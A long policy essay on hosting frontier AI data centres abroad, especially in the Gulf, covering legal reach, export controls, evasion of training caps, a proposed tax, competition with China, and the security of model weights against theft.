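American rules are harder to enforce abroad. If American investigators suspect that a company has concealed a dangerous training run, they can get a court order and search a site in Texas. To search a site in Abu Dhabi, they would need the host government's consent. Without it, they would have to rely on records and witnesses in the United States. Employees at the foreign site may also be slower to report wrongdoing, since American whistleblower law cannot protect them from a local prosecutor.

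Export controls are stricter for a foreign data centre than for a domestic one, which needs no export licence for its chips. The controls can also cover how a foreign data centre uses its chips. Since November 2026 the Commerce Department has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Few foreign AI sites are likely to be out of reach of such rules. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every foreign AI project for which they had chip data.

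### The market

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and wherever it trains the model. Moving training from Texas to Abu Dhabi therefore doesn't change the company's obligations. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A company could avoid these rules by keeping its models off the EU market, but it would give up some 450 million potential customers.

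The Act might not apply at all to a developer that never puts a powerful model on the market and uses it only for its own research, whether at home or abroad.

### The place of training

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty accused the London company Stability AI of copying millions of its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying within the United Kingdom, and Getty had no evidence that any of the training took place there, so it dropped this claim, its main one, during the trial. The High Court in London therefore did not rule on whether such training would be unlawful in Britain when it decided the case in November 2025.

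Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had imported into the UK. The judge, Joanna Smith, rejected this because the model's weights do not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point on trade marks, because some early versions of the model had produced images with Getty's watermark. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on whether the model counts as an infringing copy.

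For now, a British company can therefore avoid a British copyright claim over training by training its model elsewhere. American developers may find this harder, because a company that assembles its training data in California copies the works there before sending them to the Gulf. The EU has tried to close this gap through the AI Act, which requires providers that offer models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The Act's preamble extends this duty to models trained anywhere in the world.

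### Evading a cap on large training runs

Suppose the United States capped or paused training runs above a certain size. If the law covered only data centres on American soil, a company could train its model in Abu Dhabi and copy the weights back to the United States. If the law covered American companies wherever they trained, moving the run abroad would not make it legal.

Foreign sites are becoming large enough for the difference to matter. Washington approved 35,000 Nvidia chips for G42. If each ran at about 40 per cent of its peak speed during training, it could perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, and together the chips would reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. A run ten times larger would take about eleven months.

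A cap on American developers would still leave ways around it. A foreign partner could train the model and license it back, or a foreign developer could rent the site for its own project. To prevent this, the law could also require any American company running a data centre to report or refuse training runs above the limit, whoever the customer was.

An operator usually cannot see what a customer is computing, but it knows how many chips the customer uses and for how long. Multiplying the two by the chips' speed gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. Constant traffic between chips can also be a sign of training. A customer could try to hide a large run by splitting it between several operators, and a regulator would then have to combine their records.

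OpenAI and Oracle, the operators of Stargate UAE, are both American, so a cap on operators would apply there. Humain plans to run its own sites in Saudi Arabia, so Washington would have to rely on export controls there. Washington could attach conditions to new licences or withhold future chips, but it could not easily take back chips already in the country. If owners replace their chips about every four years, withholding new ones would work slowly, and a pause might end before it had much effect.

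### Who operates data centres outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States could regulate through operators. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they searched for data-centre projects in 193 countries using the AI search tool Perplexity, then Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear. They checked every entry by hand and compiled a sample of 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion.

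The study recorded the nationality of each project's operator, defined as a company that ran the site or provided cloud services from it. Few projects disclose their computing capacity, so the study used investment as a rough substitute.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
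| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because they tend to run the big ones. To estimate the American-operated share of computing capacity worldwide, the study starts from an estimate that 54 per cent of capacity is in the United States and adds 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent. The total is 76 per cent, or 80 per cent using the share for AI projects.

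Identifying the unknown operators could change the estimate substantially. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75 per cent of the investment, so the estimate of 48 per cent may be too low. But public information about Chinese data centres is scarce, and including more of them would probably reduce the American share. The data also stop before the Gulf agreements of May 2025. Including Stargate UAE would raise the American share, while including Humain's own sites would lower it.

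The 76 per cent is the most that Washington might control through operators. The American operators include Equinix, which often rents out space and power to customers who run their own machines. When it does, it knows less about the computing than a cloud provider would. The host government may also object. American law already requires US companies to hand over data they hold abroad when the authorities make a valid request, and this has led to negotiations with other governments. Richardson and colleagues expect that claims over computing would need similar diplomacy. The UAE might accept American limits on training in exchange for more chips, but it would have less reason to once it had the chips it wanted.

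### How a threat to leave weakens rules at home

The possibility of moving can weaken a rule even if nobody moves. Governments sometimes loosen their rules or cut taxes to attract or keep businesses, which economists call regulatory competition. A company knows much better than a legislator what a move would cost, so it can threaten to leave without meaning it. The legislator has to weigh a loss that voters would notice, such as a cancelled construction project, against a benefit that is spread across many people or may never be visible, such as a lower risk of an accident.

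A version of this arose in California in 2024 with SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would not exempt a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, giving other reasons, so it is unclear whether the warning influenced him.

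Wiener's reply would not work for a moratorium on building, because a company that leaves does escape it. President Trump has used the risk of losing data centres to argue against local limits. In August 2026 he warned that other countries would benefit if America slowed construction, and said that as a governor he would cut taxes to attract data centres (Benzinga, 2026). He also said that local officials who turn a project down are "going to be left behind" (Fox Business, *Trump says any governor or mayor should want to welcome an AI*).

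According to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026), Donald Trump wrote in September that Google had chosen Finland because getting approval in the United States seemed too difficult, which was his explanation and not Google's.

Stargate UAE makes companies' warnings that they will build abroad more believable, since they can now point to finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. Officials may also misjudge which rules a foreign site escapes. A state could then weaken its safety law to keep a data centre, even though the law would still apply to the developer if it built abroad.

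### The comparison with polluting industries

Economists have long studied whether factories move to countries with weaker environmental rules. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986 and found that American net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. Rema Hanna followed American multinationals from 1966 to 1999 and found that tighter clean-air rules led the affected companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3 per cent and their foreign output by 9 per cent. The companies did not favour developing countries, however, which suggests that lax rules were only part of why they expanded abroad.

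The effect was stronger in some industries. After the United States tightened its limit on airborne lead in 2009, battery recycling shifted to Mexico, where the limit was looser. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen found that newborns' health worsened near the Mexican plants.

These studies suggest that strict rules on land and power will push some data centres abroad. Computing may move more easily than manufacturing, since sending a model's answers across an ocean costs far less than shipping batteries. But unlike a recycling plant, an AI data centre in the Gulf needs an American export licence for its main equipment. The US government can therefore slow or stop a move in a way it could not with most factories.

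The comparison is weaker for AI safety rules. A company can escape clean-air rules by moving its plant, because those rules apply to the plant, but a law like SB 53 applies to the developer. Lead from a Mexican smelter mostly harms people nearby, while a dangerous model trained in Abu Dhabi could harm people in the United States as easily as one trained in Ohio. A government that lets the training go abroad would keep much of the risk and find the site harder to inspect.

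### Trump's proposed tax on foreign data centres

On 20 November 2026 Trump told reporters at the White House that American companies building data centres in other countries would face a "tremendous tax". According to Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026), he presented this as a way to help the American AI industry compete with China, and claimed that "China will take all of them" if data centres went abroad. He said he would not allow companies to build abroad, but also that they could if they paid.

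Trump did not specify the rate, how the tax would work, which companies would pay or when it would start. He said he had not yet told his officials about it. Bragg (2026), in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*, points out that the Constitution gives Congress the power to impose federal taxes, and that Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress or try to use existing powers. The White House repeated the remarks in a summary of the briefing, but none of its releases that day set out a policy (Stan, 2026, *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*). By early December, the administration had apparently not followed up with a bill, an order or a draft rule.

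When Trump threatened to tax US companies that build data centres overseas, his only example was a planned data centre in Finland, a democracy and NATO ally. He said his administration would not let it go ahead (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not name the company, but he had criticised Google's Finnish plans in September. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said then that he was not very worried (Suopanki, 2026, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*).

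Deciding which sites to tax would be difficult. Many foreign cloud data centres contain AI chips but also do ordinary work, as Deutscher notes in *Trump announces plan to tax US companies that build data centers abroad* (2026). Companies also build abroad for reasons unrelated to American permits. Some countries require companies to process certain data locally, and Reuters mentions payment processing as a task that needs fast responses. A tax without exemptions would penalise these sites too.

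It might also not cover Stargate UAE, because Khazna is building it and Trump did not say whether an American company that operates or rents a foreign site would have to pay.

If the tax did apply, it would not have to be very large to change a company's decision. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a lifetime cost of about $350 million would cancel the UAE's advantage for a 100-megawatt site. If the American site faced a one-year delay, it would take about $890 million.

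A tax on American companies would not stop Gulf companies from building their own data centres. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about US policy could give the region's technology companies an edge. If Humain or G42 took over projects that American companies abandoned, Washington would lose the operators through which it could enforce a cap on training. Richardson and colleagues instead recommend that the United States look for ways to keep its companies running data centres in strategically important countries.

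The tax would also conflict with the administration's export policy. Its November chip rule requires export licences for five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, but exempts many transactions with companies headquartered in the United States. The rule therefore makes building in those countries easier for American companies than for their foreign competitors, while the tax would penalise American companies for building there.

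Congress may reduce the incentive to move abroad by making it easier to build at home. On 19 November the Senate passed a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). The bill, which now goes to the House, would also make data centres pay for the energy they use and the grid upgrades they need. It could shorten the wait for electricity, but towns could still refuse data centres.

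## The argument from competition with China

Trump presented his proposed tax on foreign data centres as a way to beat China. Eighteen months earlier, his administration had defended the Gulf deals on the same ground. Competition with China can support opposite policies partly because people use it to make two different arguments.

Supporters of AI projects in the Gulf make two arguments about competition with China. The race argument is that the United States must build computing capacity wherever it can, or China will overtake it in AI. The Huawei argument is that if American companies refuse to supply the Gulf, its governments will buy from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The race argument works only if Gulf sites increase the capacity that American companies can use. The Huawei argument also covers chips that the Saudi company Humain buys and runs itself, because the aim is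 to keep Huawei out of the market.

### Who makes each argument

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, made the race argument when he called the UAE agreement "a major milestone in achieving President Trump's vision for U.S. AI dominance". The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, quoted him in May 2025 and interviewed two researchers. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft looked to the UAE for energy and capital that they argued America lacked. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) agreed that American construction was starting to stall, but worried that the most powerful sites might end up in the Gulf.

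The Huawei argument is more common among officials who want to promote exports. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in April 2025, "We also have a duty to promote American technological leadership." CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) quotes him approvingly and recommends supplying computing power abroad to "crowd out" Chinese technology, provided that the United States and its closest allies keep the most advanced training at home and offer other partners less powerful capacity.

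Nvidia has the most obvious commercial interest. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before export controls, "and so we were competing just fine". By the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip there, the Chinese government was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), a reprint of the AP story. Nvidia's experience suggests a ban can help a competitor grow. It is weaker evidence about the Gulf, because the Gulf has no chip designer on Huawei's scale.

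Opponents of the deals also cite competition with China. A group of Democratic senators called the deals "a breathtaking rollback of export control restrictions" that had helped keep America ahead.

### Aschenbrenner's case against Gulf sites

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays published in June 2024, and concluded that America should not build AI data centres in the Gulf. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI that can do the work of an expert, by about 2027. He expected them to then use it to automate AI research, which within a few years would produce systems far more capable than any person. He thought that a lead of even a few months at that point could be decisive in a war.

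Aschenbrenner concluded that "the United States must win", and that China was a serious competitor because it could build power plants quickly and steal American models. He considered the location of data centres a security question because a host country could seize a cluster or copy the model weights, so he wanted the infrastructure "controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East". He thought companies did not have to build abroad to get enough energy. He expected the largest cluster to need about 100 gigawatts by 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production, but thought the country had enough natural gas to supply it if politicians relaxed permitting rules and climate commitments.

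Supporters of the Gulf projects share his belief in a race, but they see falling behind as a bigger danger than losing control of the most important models. A site in Abu Dhabi would help with the first danger but could add to the second. The Gulf deals went ahead less than a year after the essays.

Critics replied that talk of a race helps to create one. Once officials treat AI as a matter of national survival, slowing down looks like surrender, and each country takes the other's construction as proof that it must build faster. Cautious options, such as a joint pause or shared safety rules, then become hard to defend even if both countries would be better off with them. The critics drew on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who in 2023 examined ten attempts to persuade great powers to treat dangers such as nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all humanity. The attempts tended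 to fail when governments put national security first, but some succeeded, including the agreement to protect the ozone layer.

The historical pattern does not show whether the rivalry or the talk of national security came first. Governments may talk about national security because they are already rivals, in which case changing the language would not remove the rivalry. But there are signs that each side responds to the other. In September 2026 a journalist asked Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, about calls from American AI companies for a slowdown. Xu replied that Chinese developers had less computing power, did not yet feel the same risks and needed to "speed up their pace" (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Huawei sells the chips those developers would need, so Xu also had a commercial interest in saying so.

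People can worry about China without wanting everyone to build faster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, for example, want democracies to host a larger share of the world's computing power but do not call for faster building overall. A site in Finland would serve that goal in a way that one in Abu Dhabi would not.

### How far ahead the United States is

In 2025 the United States had more than five times as much advanced AI computing capacity as China. The table compares the two countries on this and other measures. Computing capacity is in H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022.

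| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI computing capacity, 2025 | About 75% | About 14% |
| Computing power produced by the leading chip designer | Nvidia: about 25 times Huawei's | Huawei: about 4% of Nvidia's |
| Speed of a leading chip, in H100-equivalents | 2.5 (Nvidia B300) | 0.76 (Huawei Ascend 910C) |
| Large AI data centre, in H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | About 81,000 (Horinger) |
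| Electricity generated in 2024 | About 4,400 terawatt-hours | About 10,000 terawatt-hours |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of an H100. This ignores how well the software uses the chip, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese hardware. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei's engineers say the software gap has since become much smaller.

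The estimate of Nvidia's 25-fold lead comes from *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI. It combines the number of chips each company makes with the speed of each chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. By its calculations, if Huawei's production rose a hundredfold by 2027, it would still be less than half of Nvidia's. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, but neither suggests that Huawei is close to catching up.

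### What Huawei's Horinger site shows

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its size by using satellite images to identify the cooling units on each building. The number and type of units indicate how much heat they can remove, and therefore roughly how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of them appeared to be running.

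Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together have the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s. The 90 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. But SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and about eight times that of the upper bound.

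The size of one site does not show China's total computing capacity, since the country could have many medium-sized data centres. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese hubs and found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Huawei is also installing and testing a cluster of 256,000 processors, so Horinger may not be among the largest for long.

Horinger also illustrates why China's electricity does not yet give it the lead. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could run roughly 65,000 Nvidia chips, with the computing power of about 160,000 H100s. Horinger's buildings can supply more than 200 megawatts, but the Huawei chips running there have about half as much computing power.

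China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding capacity quickly. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that China's power supply could help it narrow the gap in AI. A company with plentiful power can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, but only if it can get enough chips.

Huawei's biggest obstacle is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 by 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is likely to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would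 be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

China is therefore unlikely to overtake the United States in computing capacity before 2030 just because American companies decline to build in the Gulf. American chip sales to China could make more difference. CFR estimates that three million H200 chips would give China more AI computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029. Sales have been tiny so far, with licensed H200 shipments to China making up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

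### What a Gulf site adds when chips or power are scarce

Suppose American companies can buy 100,000 chips this year and are considering sending 35,000 of them to Abu Dhabi. Their gain from doing so depends on how many chips their American sites can power.

American companies may not control all the chips they send. Adamson said that American cloud companies were operating about 80 per cent of the capacity going to the UAE. At that share, American companies would operate 28,000 of the 35,000 chips, and the last column of the table includes only those.

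| Chips that American sites can power | Running if all stay home | Running if 35,000 go to Abu Dhabi | Change in total | Change for American operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | −7,000 |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 | +20,000 | +13,000 |
| 65,000 | 65,000 | 100,000 | +35,000 | +28,000 |

The middle row is probably closest to the situation in 2026, because both chips and grid connections are scarce. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July, up 117 per cent from a year earlier, and Xu does not expect the world's supply of AI hardware to meet demand until around 2029. Any gain from a Gulf site also shrinks once the delayed American sites get power.

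The effect on the race can be roughly converted into time. CNAS cites research finding that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability halves every eight months. At that rate, a country with twice as much computing power as its rival is about eight months ahead. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, at a little over 1 per cent of American capacity, would be worth about five days. The full 5-gigawatt campus would be worth a little over three months, or less if American capacity keeps growing while G42 builds it.

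Even these figures probably overstate the benefit, because they assume that American developers would pool all their chips. By the same method, America's fivefold advantage in chips would give it a lead of about 19 months. Yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, only a little more than four months after o1 came out. Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the outputs of American models, so a lead in chips does not translate directly into a lead in models.

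Computing power matters for using AI as well as for developing it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still give it an economic advantage. Stargate UAE is planned mainly for inference, so this economic advantage is a better reason to build in the Gulf than the race to train the best model.

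### How many chips Huawei can export

Huawei wants foreign customers, but it does not have enough chips to meet demand in China. At a conference in March 2026, it presented its AI systems as a new option for the world, and it has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

At a press session on 17 September 2026, Xu said that Huawei could not meet Chinese demand and had no plan for a full expansion abroad, according to ifeng's transcript, *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026). A few countries with strong demand were getting limited supplies. Huawei's flagship training system, built from Ascend 950DT chips, was still in testing, and large-scale deliveries were due to start around the end of the year.

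Rising prices support Xu's account. Huxiu reports that quotes for the 950DT rose by 20 to 50 per cent in two months, mainly because memory became more expensive, and that the 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. Liang (2026) reports that the older 910C had already sold out in China by August. Richard Yu, another senior Huawei executive, said that China's advanced factories could not make enough chips for both phones and AI. Huawei therefore has little commercial reason to send large numbers of chips to the Gulf.

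Huawei could still supply small projects abroad. Malaysia was considering its chips for a $494 million state AI project despite an American warning (Stan, 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). When a journalist asked Xu about the project, he said Huawei put Chinese customers first and supplied a very small number of foreign customers who either could not get an alternative or wanted one. If Washington cut off the UAE and Saudi Arabia from American chips, they would become customers without an alternative. Beijing could also, for political reasons, tell Huawei to supply them at the expense of Chinese companies.

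### What Gulf buyers have bought or been offered

America has offered the Gulf far more chips than Huawei has. The UAE agreement provided for imports of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, according to CNAS, though the first large licences covered far fewer. Saudi Arabia's deals also included AMD, Amazon and Google. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had offered potential customers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand of its older 910B chips but had not closed a deal.

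Based on Cottier and Bye's figures, Huawei would have to deliver some 230,000 910Cs to replace the 70,000 Nvidia chips licensed for G42 and Humain in November 2025, which are equivalent to about 175,000 H100s. That is a quarter of all the 910Cs it had sold by the end of March 2026. Matching 500,000 Nvidia chips a year would take more than 1.6 million 910Cs annually, nearly twice the number it had sold in total. Newer Ascend chips are faster, so Huawei would need fewer of them, but it is short of those too.

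Huawei therefore could not replace Stargate UAE any time soon. It could probably supply a few thousand chips for government services, enough to give Gulf negotiators a credible alternative for small projects. Gulf buyers would also have to move their software to unfamiliar hardware, although DeepSeek has released tools that make this easier. Buying from Huawei would also break the UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China, and the UAE could lose far more computing power as a result than it gained.

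The Huawei argument could become stronger by the end of the decade. Xu thinks Chinese supply may not catch up with demand until after 2029, even later than world supply, and Huawei's first AI chip with a new stacked design is not due until 2030. Supporters of the Gulf deals can reply that Washington should sign up customers before then, because a country that has built its data centres and software around Nvidia chips is less likely to switch. Egan similarly calls computing infrastructure "sticky". But this argument supports selling to the Gulf over several years, which leaves Washington time to insist on security conditions. It also mainly supports selling chips for ordinary commercial use, since a customer can become dependent on American technology without hosting the weights of the most advanced American models.

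## Theft and sabotage of AI models

A government could steal a frontier model's weights without the developer ever finding out, or secretly alter the model and so influence everyone who relied on it. Both are possible in the United States too. A site in the Gulf adds to the danger mainly because the government that might do these things, or let another country do them, also controls the police and the border.

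Chinese intelligence may be more likely than the host government to steal a model from a data centre in a country such as the UAE. The UAE can buy access to American models, while leading American developers block users in China, so China has more to gain from a stolen copy. Chinese agents could target data centres in a third country if American sites were harder to get into.

### What an intelligence service would want

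Weights are the most obvious target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023. Running such a model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per 750 words. A one-terabyte model fits in the combined memory of 13 Nvidia H100s, so even a country short of chips could run a stolen model for a hacking unit, though not for a hundred million users.

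The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. It suggests that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That estimate seems high for a single set of weights, since DeepSeek needed only months to match OpenAI's o1 and a stolen model loses value as developers release better ones.

Training methods could be worth more to China than model weights in the long run. At the rate of progress CNAS cites, a developer who learned new methods eight months early would get about twice as much out of the same chips, which would help China because it is short of chips. Methods are also easier to steal than weights, since an engineer can remember them. But most of the people who know the methods, and most of the files that describe them, are in the United States, and a foreign site that only runs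 finished models exposes fewer methods.

User data may interest the host government most, because it can pay for access to the model but can't buy users' conversations, including those of exiles. People tell chatbots about their health, employers and politics, and Stargate UAE is meant to serve a region where several governments jail their critics.

Distillation lets a developer capture some of a model's value without physical access to a data centre. The developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies warned that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The resulting model is usually weaker than the original. Stealing the weights becomes more attractive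 as developers get better at blocking distillation.

### How attackers could reach the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts on security and AI and compiled 38 methods of attack in nine groups, including hacking, stolen passwords, bribery and extortion, physical entry, and tampering with equipment before delivery. Attackers had already used most of the methods against other kinds of systems. Only one method has to work, so a data centre that is well protected against hackers may still be vulnerable to a bribed technician.

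Model weights are large, which makes them slow to steal over a network. Sending one terabyte takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about three months at 1 megabit per second. An operator that limits how fast data can leave therefore has more time to notice a theft. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, listed such limits among its main security controls in its February 2026 risk report. These limits don't prevent someone from carrying the weights out of the building on a drive.

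Most of RAND's experts considered insiders a serious risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless a company limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

Equipment is another weak point. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that someone could tamper with servers, cables or cooling systems before installation. Spies can also learn secrets such as encryption keys by measuring the electromagnetic signals that chips give off, and IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly protected against this.

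Many data centres rent space to several companies at once, an arrangement called colocation. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that colocation accounts for more than 90 per cent of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity. It warns that a Chinese tenant could have servers inches from an American company's, with short-term contractors moving between the two, but gives no example of a theft that happened this way. A frontier training cluster fills whole buildings, so shared space is a more realistic problem for inference in crowded markets such as Malaysia than for a dedicated campus in Abu Dhabi.

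### RAND's five security levels

RAND ranks security by the strongest attacker a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guarded data centres, weights kept only on servers |
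| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Tight control over who can use the weights, searches for hidden devices, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network except when serving users, eight independent layers |

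In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. The top of the scale is also the least certain part. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could do much to hinder the most capable states.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, estimates that leading AI companies are at roughly SL3, with a few SL4 measures, such as Anthropic letting only pre-approved software run on employees' devices. Lisa Thiergart gives a slightly lower estimate in the talk *Security*, saying that most companies are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. Both estimates are outsiders' judgements that nobody can check, because companies do not publish enough information.

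Anthropic's published statements fit these estimates. In February 2026 it said that it aimed to protect its most capable models against criminals and corporate spies, and that defending them against nation-states and sophisticated insiders would take security "beyond what we've currently achieved". In April it made security a company-wide priority. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default.

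According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic's next risk report still excluded nation-state attackers and said that no frontier developer could reliably stop them. A capable intelligence service that made a real effort could therefore probably steal a leading model from a site in the United States.

### What a non-democratic host adds

RAND's estimates mostly assume that the attacker is a foreign government working in secret. RAND warns that weights will be "significantly harder" to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for operations on their own soil. IAPS likewise expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable. These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured the difference, but its likely causes are fairly clear.

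A data centre needs guards, electricians and technicians on site. The host government can pressure them or their families, and in the UAE, where most workers are foreigners, it can also revoke their residency. An American company could fly in its own staff for the most sensitive jobs, but the host government decides who gets a visa.

The host government also has easier physical access, so it could tamper with a data centre without having to break in. Servers pass through its customs, and crews from state utilities have a legitimate reason to visit the site. In Abu Dhabi, Khazna controlled the Stargate buildings for more than a year during construction, before most of the computers arrived. The UAE's national security adviser controls Khazna's parent company, G42. None of this is evidence that anyone has tampered with the site.

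The FBI would need Emirati help to investigate a theft at the site. The UAE might readily help if the suspect were a Chinese agent it also wanted to catch, but it would be unlikely to if the suspect were an Emirati official.

Democracies also spy at home, and a British or Finnish agency might be tempted to steal a frontier model. But a company there could go to court or to the press, and the agency would have to answer to parliament. Judging by Freedom House's scores, the UAE has no independent courts. A host government can also demand access openly, by law, and even close allies may do this.

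The Emirati government's strongest reason not to steal model weights is that it wants hundreds of thousands of American chips, and Washington would probably stop licensing them if it caught the UAE stealing. This also gives Abu Dhabi a good reason to protect the site, at least against China. The restraint would weaken if relations with Washington had already broken down or the UAE no longer needed more chips. It is also weaker for user data, because looking up a few accounts is much harder to detect than copying a terabyte of weights.

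### The Saudi agents at Twitter

Saudi Arabia has already recruited an employee of an American technology company. Ahmad Abouammo managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. In December 2014 he met a Saudi official in London, who gave him a luxury watch that he later valued at $42,000. He then repeatedly looked up private information on accounts, including one belonging to a prominent critic of the royal family, and received two payments of $100,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a foreign agent, among other crimes, and a judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*).

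In June 2026 the US Supreme Court overturned a former Twitter employee's conviction for falsifying a document, because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The ruling left in place his conviction for acting as a Saudi agent (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*).

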